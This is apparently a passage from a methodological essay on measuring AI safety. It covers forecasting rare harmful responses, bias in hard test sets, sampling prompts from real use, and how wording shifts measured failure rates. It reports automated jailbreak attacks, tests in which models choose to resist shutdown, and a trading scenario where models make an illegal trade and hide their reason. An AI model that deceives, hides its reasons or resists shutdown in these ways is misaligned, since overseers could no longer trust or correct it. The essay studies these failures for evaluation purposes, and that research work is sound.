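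Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but often extremely small. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the top ten.

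The forecasts did better on the share of queries whose p exceeds a given threshold, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. They were also much more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment, which sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When no tested query succeeded more than half the time but one in the larger batch did, the forecasts were right about this 75% of the time.

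Jones and colleagues ran a similar experiment without an attacker. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior on open-ended tasks.

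Rare failures also add up. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk could be high even though no single query was likely to produce a harmful response. An evaluator who looks only for a single prompt that is likely to produce one would miss this risk.

The method estimates worst-case risk, but it still needs a defined population of prompts. It assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the risk of the worst of 100,000 queries depends on who writes them. In the main experiments on dangerous substances, a single set of instructions to one language model defined the distribution for each substance. Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and they did not study this. Their largest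 test also covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but ten points are weak evidence for that.

The alternative is to search for the worst prompt, using software that keeps modifying a prompt until the model fails. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching among the wrong prompts. It finds the worst case it can with a certain amount of effort, but much worse cases may exist. Beyer and colleagues likewise distinguish true worst-case robustness, where no input produces a violation, from the practical question of whether known attacks succeed in reasonable time. Most research addresses the practical question, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the difficulty of an attack.

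This matters most when comparing models. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on one small open model with several reasonable settings, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. On another model, mishandling a single invisible space character reduced the success rate from 91% to 63%. If model A withstands an attack that breaks model B, A may be more robust, or the attack software may have worked less well on A.

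### Prompts that broke an earlier model

One common way to build a hard test set is to try many prompts on an existing model and keep those that make it fail. The resulting set is biased against that model, and often against related models.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 candidate prompts, and models A and B are equally safe on them. Each model fails half the time on 200 of the prompts and never on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 10%. The two sets of 200 have 100 prompts in common. The evaluator runs every prompt once on A and keeps the prompts that A fails.

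| Kind of prompt | Number of candidates | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spot of both | 100 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Weak spot of A only | 100 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Weak spot of B only | 100 | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Neither | 700 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When the evaluator runs both models on the 100 prompts in the new set, A fails 50% of the time and B 25%. A appears twice as dangerous as B, although the two are equally safe. If the evaluator reuses A's original runs, A's failure rate is 100%.

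Suppose A has a successor that keeps 80 of the 100 weak spots that only A had and replaces the other 20 with new ones elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is still 10%, but its failure rate on the hard set is 45%. A buyer who compared the successor with B on the hard set would draw the wrong conclusion, even though the successor was not used to select the prompts.

A mixed model can't correct this. With many runs per prompt, A and B differ by 25 points on the hard set, with a standard error of about 2.5 when the prompts are treated as a random sample. The confidence interval is narrow and far from the true difference of zero.

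The bias can also reverse. Suppose A's developer trains it to pass those 100 prompts without changing its behavior on any others. A's failure rate on the set falls to zero while B's remains 25%. Both models still fail 10% of the time on fresh prompts of the same kind.

Safety datasets can favor particular models even when their prompts do not. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a phrase supplied by the dataset, nearly always something like "Sure, here". Models that would normally agree using different words are harder to push toward this phrase, so they appear more robust than they are. Beyer and colleagues used a harmless request for a blog post to measure how natural such an opening was for 25 models, and found large differences. The phrase was extremely unnatural for several models with extra safety training, probably because their training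 data contained similar openings. Beyer and colleagues also describe a model trained to resist one such attack. It held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed for the same phrases, but remained vulnerable to one that relied much less on them.

An evaluator can reduce the selection bias by selecting prompts the same way for both models. In the example, keeping every prompt on which either A or B fails once would produce about 175 prompts, and on new runs both models would fail about 36% of the time. The comparison is then fair, although 36% is far above their true rate of 10%. OpenAI has used real traffic to study the separate question of how such inflated rates relate to failures in use. The set would still make a third model with different weak spots look better than it is. If the evaluator also keeps the selection rule and the prompts that neither model failed, later users can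 test a new model on a random part of the original 1,000 and see how much of its good result came from the selection.

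## The case for sampling prompts from real use

An evaluator can fit the right mixed model and still get a badly wrong answer if the tested prompts differ from the ones the conclusion is about. Some researchers therefore see the choice of prompts as a bigger part of the problem than the statistical model. This view goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who died in 1955, nine years before Coleman objected to studies of word lists.

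### Brunswik's representative design

Brunswik accused other psychologists of a double standard. They sampled people carefully, but they tested those people in whatever situations were convenient and then generalized to other situations without any justification. He proposed representative design, which samples the situations too. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how he tried this in a 1944 study of how well people judge size. An experimenter followed a student through her daily life over four weeks, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured it. This gave 180 situations that no researcher had picked. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik as saying that the sample might not represent life perfectly but did so better than any laboratory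 design could.

Brunswik also objected to varying one thing at a time. If every object in a laboratory test is the same distance away, a bigger object always casts a bigger image on the eye, so the experimenter can't tell whether people are responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. Brunswik called such variables "tied". A factorial design, which tests every combination of several variables equally often, has the opposite fault: it "unties" variables that go together in life and may create combinations that never occur. For example, a safety evaluator might cross five claimed professions with ten kinds of request, testing a dentist asking about explosives as often as a nurse asking about a drug dose. If the model's behavior depends on whether the profession fits the request, the average over all 50 combinations describes its behavior with a mix of users that doesn't exist.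 Brunswik preferred to keep the natural correlations in the test materials and separate the variables in the analysis.

Evaluators who want realistic tests often ask for "ecological validity". Brunswik used this term for how well a cue predicts the thing a person is trying to judge, measured by the correlation between them. If defendants with strong ties to their community rarely run away while on bail, community ties have high ecological validity as a cue for a judge. Later psychologists used the term for the realism of an experiment or for how well its results generalize, a change that Dhami and colleagues consider unfortunate. Brunswik's meaning is still useful because a benchmark score is a cue to how a model will behave in use, and a realistic-looking benchmark could turn out to be a poor cue.

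Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond later allowed invented cases if they kept the statistical properties of real ones, including how often each feature occurs and which features occur together. An evaluator who writes synthetic prompts to match real traffic is attempting the same thing, and it is easy to do badly. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies of human judgment in Brunswik's tradition, 42 of which used invented cases. Of those 42, 33 combined the features factorially without removing unrealistic combinations, and only three combined them representatively.

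### How much representative sampling changed results

The clearest evidence that sampling matters comes from research on overconfidence. Typically, people answer questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people, and say how confident they are. For decades, people's confidence in these studies exceeded their accuracy. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues suggested that researchers had been choosing too many misleading questions. For example, someone who knows that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports will sensibly guess Atlanta, but Baltimore had more people at the time.

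One study compared people's confidence and accuracy on a selected set of questions and on pairs of German cities drawn at random. On the selected questions, average confidence was 66.7% and accuracy was 52.9%, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. On the random pairs, confidence was 70.8% and accuracy was 71.7%. A later review of 130 data sets also found clear overconfidence on selected questions and almost none on representative ones, even after allowing for difficulty. A mixed model fitted only to the selected questions could not have revealed this difference. It would have widened the interval around the 13.8-point gap but left it centered there.

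Other results are less dramatic. In one experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe one "knew it all along", 42% of selected questions produced the bias, compared with 29% of representative ones. Dhami and colleagues also found nine studies that compared how people weigh evidence in representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported differences and three did not, and the methods varied too much for a firm conclusion. In visual perception, one group of researchers found little or no effect of sampling. An unrepresentative set of prompts therefore won't always give a misleading result, but an evaluator who has only that set can't tell whether the result is misleading.

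### Why random effects are not enough

Yarkoni's remedy for narrow studies was to treat more of their features as random factors. *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, a 2022 commentary on Yarkoni's paper, disputes this. Wike and Church's objection to Clark also applies to Yarkoni's remedy, because researchers pick stimuli they expect to produce an effect instead of drawing them at random.

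A mixed model assumes that tested and untested items are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been drawn from the same population. Random sampling guarantees this. Without it, exchangeability has to be assumed, and the test scores can't confirm it because they contain no information about untested items.

The cost of a wrong assumption is easy to calculate. Let v again be the variance of the difference between models A and B across items, and let d be the gap between their average difference on the evaluator's kind of prompt and their average difference in real use. With S items and enough runs to ignore the noise between runs,

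expected squared error = v/S + d²

With v at 0.04, as before, and 400 items, the standard error is 1 percentage point, so the 95% interval extends about 2 points either side of the estimate. Adding items would not reduce d, and if d is 5 points, this interval will contain the true difference in real use about once in 1,000 tests.

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) also puts the choice of stimuli ahead of the statistical model, but its main aim is internal validity, which is confidence that an effect has the cause the researcher thinks it has. It describes the usual way of choosing stimuli in psychology as unsystematic, undocumented and impossible to reproduce. It proposes Mix-and-Match, a reproducible procedure for drawing stimuli from defined groups, with a form for disclosing how they were chosen. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues that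 five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often more than enough for internal validity, and that researchers should look at the result for each stimulus instead of only the average.

A stimulus plot sorts the stimuli by the size of their effect and shows how much spread chance alone would produce if the true effect were the same for every stimulus. Simonsohn applied it to a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret when the wrongdoing was intentional. The average over 20 pairs of stories supported this, but nearly half of the pairs didn't show the effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get him help, not to punish him.

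In another study, a confident pose seemed to make no difference, on average, to how often participants chose Black partners (23% in one pose, 22% in the other). But for about half of the photographed people, pose had a significant effect, in one direction or the other. Two AI models with the same average failure rate could differ just as much on individual items, and a buyer would want to know which items those are.

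Simonsohn's approach suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the threat of being shut down causes a model to deceive. Five carefully matched scenarios might be enough to answer that question, but they would not show how often users will encounter deception, which depends on how common such situations are.

### What 50 paraphrases represent

Evaluators often try to cover variation in wording by having a language model paraphrase each item. Suppose it writes 50 versions of a request. These are a sample of what that model writes when given that instruction, and they will probably be grammatical, complete and about equally clear. Real users misspell words, leave out context, paste in long documents and refer back to something they said ten messages ago. The 50 paraphrases may be exchangeable with a 51st from the same source, but not with what users type.

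A field experiment on racial discrimination had a similar problem. Researchers created about 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles with 197 pairs of AI-generated photographs, each pair showing a Black and a white version of the same young man. They sent more than 30,000 requests to connect, and people accepted those from the white profiles about 3 percentage points more often. In *LinkedOut*, Simonsohn (2025) noticed that the effect varied across the pairs no more than chance would predict. With 197 different men, some should have been much more appealing than others. The photographs were so alike that Simonsohn was not confident that the eight most extreme ones showed more than one Black man and one white man.

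A mixed model fitted to these data would estimate almost no variation between pairs and produce a narrow interval. The interval might be right for more photographs from the same generator, but it is weak evidence about men in general. Low variation across 50 paraphrases is just as ambiguous, because it could mean either that the wording hardly matters or that the paraphrases hardly differ. The same limitation applies to Messing's paraphrases on MMLU and to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). That paper systematically paraphrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks may compare models reasonably well but overestimate their absolute performance. An evaluator could check whether the paraphrases are adequate by collecting a few dozen real phrasings of the same requests and comparing the failure rates.

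### Building a defensible sample

The evaluator first defines the population specifically enough that two people could agree on whether a prompt belongs to it, such as "messages that adults in the United States sent to this assistant in October" rather than "prompts from users." The evaluator then chooses whether to sample messages or users. A random sample of messages mostly represents heavy users, but it suits a claim about the share of responses that fail. A random sample of users gives each person equal weight, which suits a claim about the share of people who encounter a failure.

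The evaluator next needs a sampling frame, the actual list from which to draw prompts. Brunswik had to have someone followed around campus, but AI developers' systems can record the situations in which people use a model. The frame will still have gaps, which may include business customers whose contracts forbid storing data, users who opted out, and conversations that people deleted, perhaps because they were sensitive.

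A simple random sample from the frame would contain mostly routine requests. The evaluator can instead stratify by dividing the frame into groups, such as coding, health and emotional support, and drawing enough prompts from each. The evaluator can also draw extra prompts from groups where failures are rare or serious, as long as the analysis later weights each group by its share of real use. The overall difference between the two models is then the sum of W × D over all the groups, where W is a group's share of real use and D is the difference between the models in that group.

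Yu and colleagues propose a simple version of this weighting to make safety benchmark results more relevant to risk. For each category of harmful request, they multiply the share that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of a benchmark's hate and toxicity prompts and 2.2% of its self-harm prompts. Hате and toxicity requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, at 1.4 per 1,000 compared with 0.5, so the estimated rate of failures in use is about six times as high, at roughly 7 per 100,000 requests compared with 1. The method corrects for how common each category is, but not for differences within a category, so it still assumes that the benchmark's self-harm prompts resemble what users in distress write.

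The evaluator may also want to weight failures by harm, since a wrong answer about medication can matter more than a hundred faulty spreadsheet formulas. These weights are value judgments, so they are best published separately from the failure rates. The evaluator should also state the limits of the result, including which dates, languages and products the sampling frame covered and which groups it missed.

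### When the mix of uses reverses a comparison

Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B on three kinds of request. A company that runs a coding platform and another that runs a companion app are each choosing between the two models.

| Kind of request | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Share of use, coding platform | Share of use, companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 1% | 3% | 80% | 10% |
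| Health questions | 4% | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| Emotional support | 10% | 4% | 5% | 70% |

On the coding platform, A would fail on 1.9% of requests and B on 3.2%. On the companion app, A would fail on 7.9% and B on 3.9%. If the test had 1,000 separate items of each kind, each run once on each model, the standard errors of the differences between A and B would be about 0.5 points for the coding platform and 0.8 for the companion app, even without any gain from pairing. So on the same data, A is significantly safer for the coding platform and B is significantly safer for the companion app. An unweighted average would favor B, 3.7% to 5.0%, although neither company's users divide their requests equally.

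Neither company needs to know its exact mix of requests. Health questions don't affect the comparison, so A fails less often whenever coding requests outnumber emotional ones by more than three to one. Weighting failures by harm could change the choice again. If a failure on a health question counts as much as five coding failures, and one in emotional support as much as ten, then A's weighted total on the coding platform is 8.8 per 100 requests and B's is 7.4, so B becomes the better choice there too.

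In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied how much the weighting of prompts affects comparisons between models. They point out that weighting every prompt equally assumes that the benchmark represents some target use, which its builders have usually not defined. They took four benchmarks of reasoning and summarization, with 8 to 14 language models on each, and grouped prompts on which the models tended to succeed or fail together. Changing the weights within these groups, or keeping only one prompt from each, moved some models by up to five places in the ranking.

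They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores moved by up to 10% on three benchmarks and by up to 3% on the fourth, CNN/Daily Mail, which tests news summaries. The top two models on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, swapped places in about half of the weightings. The order almost never changed on CNN/Daily Mail.

The swap on ANLI is weaker evidence than it looks. Randomly weighting 1,200 separate prompts is a standard way to estimate ordinary sampling error (the Bayesian bootstrap), so the result mainly means that the two models were nearly tied. A new group of users would change the weight of whole categories at once, as in the example of the two companies, and could move scores further. Another finding from the same paper is more useful for stratifying. On ANLI, prompts tended to produce the same pattern of successes and failures across models when people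 gave similar reasons for a model's mistake, such as poor arithmetic, but not when the prompts had similar text. Strata based only on topic could therefore miss the differences that matter most.

### Objections to relying on real use

The most dangerous situations are usually absent from ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 involves someone planning a serious attack, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. Stratifying helps only if the developer can already recognize such conversations in its logs. Dhami and colleagues describe the same difficulty in psychology. In research on a group decision problem, only 456 of 300,000 randomly generated cases (0.15%) were situations of interest, so they consider representative sampling futile for studying them.

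They also describe a study that shows what each kind of sample is good for. Researchers wanted to know which of several strategies people use to pick the most profitable company from a group. When they drew the groups at random, the strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time, so the researchers could hardly distinguish between them. Selecting groups on which the strategies disagreed solved that problem, but the average strategy then predicted only 51% of people's choices instead of 81%. Deliberately hard prompts involve the same trade-off. A developer needs both kinds of test and should report them separately, because averaging them gives a result that applies to neither attackers nor ordinary users.

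A second difficulty is that use changes after release. Old conversations reflect what people asked of an older model. If the new one can work alone for hours with access to a user's files, people will give it jobs that don't appear in the logs. Reweighting can correct for changes in the proportions of familiar requests if the failure rate within each category stays the same, but it can't account for a category that nobody has tested.

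Outsiders also can't see the data. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, describes Brunswik's demands as a high methodological standard, and for AI the companies that hold the logs are best placed to meet it. OpenAI can replay its own users' conversations to a new model, but an independent evaluator usually has to rely on public collections, whose contributors may differ greatly from a company's customers. The developer also controls which conversations can be sampled, so it could leave out embarrassing ones without anyone noticing. Publishing the share of use in each category would partly help, because outsiders could then weight their own prompts without reading anyone's conversations, though they would still have to trust the published shares.

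### Varying many conditions on purpose

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, propose a different way to generalize, called integrative experiment design. They argue that social scientists run experiments one at a time and assume that the findings will eventually fit together, but that this happens inefficiently or not at all. In their approach, researchers define a space of possible experiments, with one dimension for each condition that could matter. They then run experiments at many points in that space and judge theories by how well they predict the results at new points.

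For a deception test, the dimensions might include how much is at stake, how long the conversation has lasted, whether the model has been told to succeed no matter what, and whether the scenario suggests it would be caught. The evaluator would generate several hundred scenarios from different parts of the space, instead of using 20 finished ones, and estimate how the failure rate depends on each dimension. The evaluator could apply that estimate to any mix of uses, including one that doesn't exist yet, which addresses the problem of changing use.

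The approach depends on choosing the right dimensions, and it can produce the unnatural combinations that Brunswik complained about. In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues replied to Almaatouq and colleagues that sampling real situations is a more realistic alternative. Musslick and coauthors argue separately that the approach risks being "prematurely exploitative" in fields where researchers are still working out which experiments capture what they want to study. This concern applies strongly to scheming, where Summerfield and colleagues question whether the existing scenarios measure it at all. A detailed map of 500 variations on a flawed scenario could still be about the wrong behavior. Evaluators with access to some real traffic can test such a map by using it to predict failure rates on a random sample of real prompts before running them.

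## How much a model's measured safety changes with wording and repetition

One wording per test item is enough if a model fails equally often however an evaluator phrases the request. Otherwise, the choice of wording adds error that repeating the same prompts can't reduce.

Rewording prompts can change a model's average failure rate on a test, or it can change which items the model fails without changing the average. Repeating a prompt with the same wording can also change the result for an item. Researchers need to measure this random variation before attributing a change to the wording.

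### One scenario in 200 wordings

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports an experiment on a single well-known scenario, which Scheurer and colleagues first released in November 2023. The model plays a trading agent for a company in financial trouble. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would not approve of using it. The model can make the illegal trade or refuse. In the original research, GPT-4 frequently made the trade and then hid its reason.

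Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, wrote 200 new versions with the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Aithos gave each model every version 100 times and recorded how often the model made the trade.

Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade in any version. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs on the published wording, but in only about 1% on the much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs on the published wording, at similar rates on versions of similar length, and almost never on much shorter or much longer ones. The older Llama 2 did worse as the prompt got longer, and its results on the published wording were similar to those on other versions of that length. Four more models, including Claude Haiku 3, did worst on the published wording and versions close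 to it in length.

An evaluator testing Llama 3.3 could therefore have reported almost any failure rate, depending on which version they wrote. But length changed along with wording, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The much shorter versions may also have left out some of what makes the trade tempting. Scheurer and colleagues had found that the violation rate depends on details such as the pressure on the model and its chance of being caught, so a version without those details is closer to a different test item than to a rewording of the same one.

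All 200 versions also describe one situation, so they provide little information about other scenarios.

### Why the published wording did worst

Aithos suspects that the scenario entered the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and taught them to repeat the misconduct it describes. This is a guess, since the experiment did not vary any model's training data. Some older models also did worst on the published wording or close to it, even though they finished training before the scenario came out. For those models, Aithos suggests that the original's combination of length, structure and framing is effective at eliciting misconduct. This could also explain the newer models' results.

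Selection could also produce the pattern. A scenario becomes well known partly because it makes models misbehave, so the published wording is likely to be unusually good at doing so, and most changes would weaken it. Qwen 3's results also fit poorly with memorization of the exact text, because the model did about as badly on other versions of similar length. Comparing copies of one model trained with and without the scenario would be a much better test.

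*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, an earlier Aithos study of the same scenario, separated the changes more carefully by comparing 36 versions, some of which changed only the names or the formatting. It ran each version 300 times on each of seven models. Changing only the company's name had a large effect on Llama 3.3, which made the illegal trade in 88.3% of runs at Phoenix Asset Management, 77.3% at WhiteStone Inc, 53.0% at Granite Capital and 43.0% at Meridian Partners. With 300 runs per name, each rate has a standard error of less than 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap between the highest and lowest rates. Length and missing pressure can't explain it either, because only the name changed.

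Llama 3.3's violation rates spanned 88.7 points across all 36 versions. If the wording made no difference, the rates from 36 batches of 300 runs would typically span no more than about 12 points. DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B also varied far more between versions than between repeated batches of the original. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.

### A wider test with few base prompts

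In mid-2026, participants in an AI safety training program spent five days testing many more models and kinds of rewording. They gave 14 models three tests, of honesty, attempts to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model rewrote each base prompt in 26 ways, such as changing the format, adding typos or changing the tone. The team expected more capable models' results to vary less across rewordings, and deeper changes to have larger effects.

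The results supported neither expectation. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's scores more than repeating the original did. The other two tests showed this less clearly, and the direction of the changes differed between models and tests. The only consistent pattern was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. That trend depended heavily on a few weak Llama models, and the team acknowledged the risk of picking out one result from many.

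The project used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, and it ran each rewording only four times. The honesty and persuasion tests scored each response as pass or fail, so a rate based on four runs could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. An effect of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed in these two tests, so the lack of a trend with capability is weak evidence that no trend exists. The sycophancy test used a continuous scale, which may be one reason it gave the clearest signal.

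### Stable averages, unstable items

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks into four other forms: a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered every form at temperature zero, and a judge model marked whether each response gave usable harmful help.

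| Model | Unsafe, standard wording | Unsafe, paraphrase | Unsafe, average of the four other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 15.0% |

Paraphrasing moved the average by less than 2 points for four of the models and by about 5 for DeepSeek-V3. Results for individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of all requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form.

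To test whether chance could explain this, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 each request in its standard wording five times. The text of the responses often changed, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe on either model. Changing the form had exposed new failures on 6.2% of requests for GPT-4o mini and 9.2% for DeepSeek-V3. This comparison is the clearest evidence that wording affects safety beyond chance variation. "Wording" here includes language and framing, though, and most of the forms go well beyond a paraphrase.

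Zhou and colleagues conclude that the standard wording underestimates unsafe behavior, which is true if an attacker tries all five forms. If a request counts as unsafe whenever any form succeeds, the unsafe rate is 1.3 to 2.2 times the rate for the standard wording. But this rate can't be lower than the standard wording's, because the standard wording is one of the five forms. The table shows no such bias in the average failure rate. The standard wording had a higher rate than the average of the other forms for three models and a lower rate for two.

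Counting any failure among several attempts can also make ordinary variation look like a special weakness. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested small rewordings on two GPT-4-series models. Both refused more than 94% of the time overall, but about a third of the prompts they had originally refused got through in at least one rewording. If every rewording of every prompt had the same 6% chance of getting through, seven rewordings per prompt would be enough to produce that figure.

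Zhou and colleagues also put 250 harmless prompts through the same process, and 6% to 18% of them got an answer in the standard wording but a refusal in some other form. The harmless and harmful prompts covered different subjects, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that rewording makes a model's decisions less predictable in general, rather than only weakening its safeguards.

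### How much changes when the wording stays the same

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) kept the wording of each request fixed and varied only the sampling. Four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) each answered 876 harmful requests under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds. A judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 settings.

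Some of that range comes from the scoring. With three labels, a request can change label when a refusal becomes only slightly more helpful. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label. That falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as a failure and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Pooling the temperatures also raises the number, and few evaluators would mix settings this way. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1.

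The judge also added noise. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text all five times at temperature zero, but the judge's labels still varied for nine of them. This may help explain why Larsen found changes at temperature zero and Zhou and colleagues found none. Larsen's judge ran at its normal temperature and chose among three labels, while Zhou and colleagues' judge ran at temperature zero and decided only whether a response was unsafe. The two studies also tested different models.

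Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. The unstable requests were mostly ones where the right answer is debatable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

Larsen also estimated how often an evaluator who samples only one response would get a label that differs from the majority label for that request. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened about 7.5% of the time when all temperatures were pooled. At a fixed temperature, the rate was 1.3% at 0 and 9.7% at 1. Larsen calls these disagreements misclassifications and recommends at least three runs per request.

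That advice suits an evaluator who needs a verdict on each request, such as a developer checking whether an old problem has come back. It is less suitable for estimating an overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 30% of runs on each of 100 requests. The majority label for every request is "safe", so running each request once would "misclassify" about 30 of them. But those single runs correctly put the average failure rate at about 30%, while the majority labels put it at zero.

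### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing a prompt's separators, spacing and capitalization could greatly affect a model's score on classification tasks. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity reported in such studies comes from rigid scoring. A program that looks for "(B)" may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote "the second option". Another common method ignores the written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option. With either method, a new prompt template can change the score without changing what the model knows.

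One study tested seven models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, using 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program scored the answers by rigid matching, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognize equivalent answers, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

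This is strong evidence about average accuracy, but verdicts on individual questions were less stable. In the same paper, people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark, and 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues consider this agreement high, but about a quarter of the questions still changed verdict, and rigid scoring software can't explain those changes because people did the scoring.

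Rigid scoring can also hide failures in a safety test. Zhou and colleagues tried a program that searched responses for set phrases, and it labeled fewer than 1% of them unsafe. Their judge model had labeled between about 4% and 20% unsafe, depending on the model and the form. A program that finds almost no failures would make any model look insensitive to wording.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions without changing the right answers, then measured how much of the variance in each model's results came from differences between items and how much from differences between versions of the same item. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These results seem to support the opposite conclusion to Hua and colleagues'.

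These shares overstate the effect of rewording alone. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so the variance between versions includes chance, and they describe this variance as an upper bound. Their changes also included typos, extra punctuation and added text. The largest average drop from paraphrasing was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered the two models' scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively.

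A model's overall score can also stay stable when wording accounts for a large share of the variance in its results. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 items. A model never fails on 640 of them, always fails on 40, and fails on the other 320 in half of their possible wordings. With one randomly chosen wording per item, it fails on about 200 items, or 20%. Yet exactly half of the variance comes from differences between wordings of the same item, and the verdict on almost a third of the items depends on the wording. Hua and colleagues, who emphasize the stable score, and Romanou and colleagues, who emphasize the unstable items, can therefore both be right about the same model.

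The average stays stable only if the test has many items, so that independent changes largely cancel out. Llama 3.3's failure rates under the four company names had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If rewording moved every scenario's failure rate by that much, independently of the others, the overall rate would typically move by about 1 point with 400 scenarios and by nearly 5 points with 20. The studies that found stable averages used hundreds of items, so they don't show that one wording is enough for a small set of deception scenarios.

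### What is known about newer models

Most evidence on rewording comes from small or old models, and there is little for newer ones. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) measured how consistently models treated paraphrases of the same request, and reports 87% to 89% for Claude models and 75% for GPT-5.2. It suggests that GPT-5.2's safety decisions are more random. If so, some of the inconsistency would appear even if the wording stayed the same. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 refused a benchmark prompt but did not consistently refuse related prompts that tested the same safety property. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

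The evidence on repetition is better. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 110 office tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm. In one, a manager asks for a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the model has to keep the reason off a calendar the whole company can read. Each model tried every task five times, and stopping to ask the user for a decision counted as safe.

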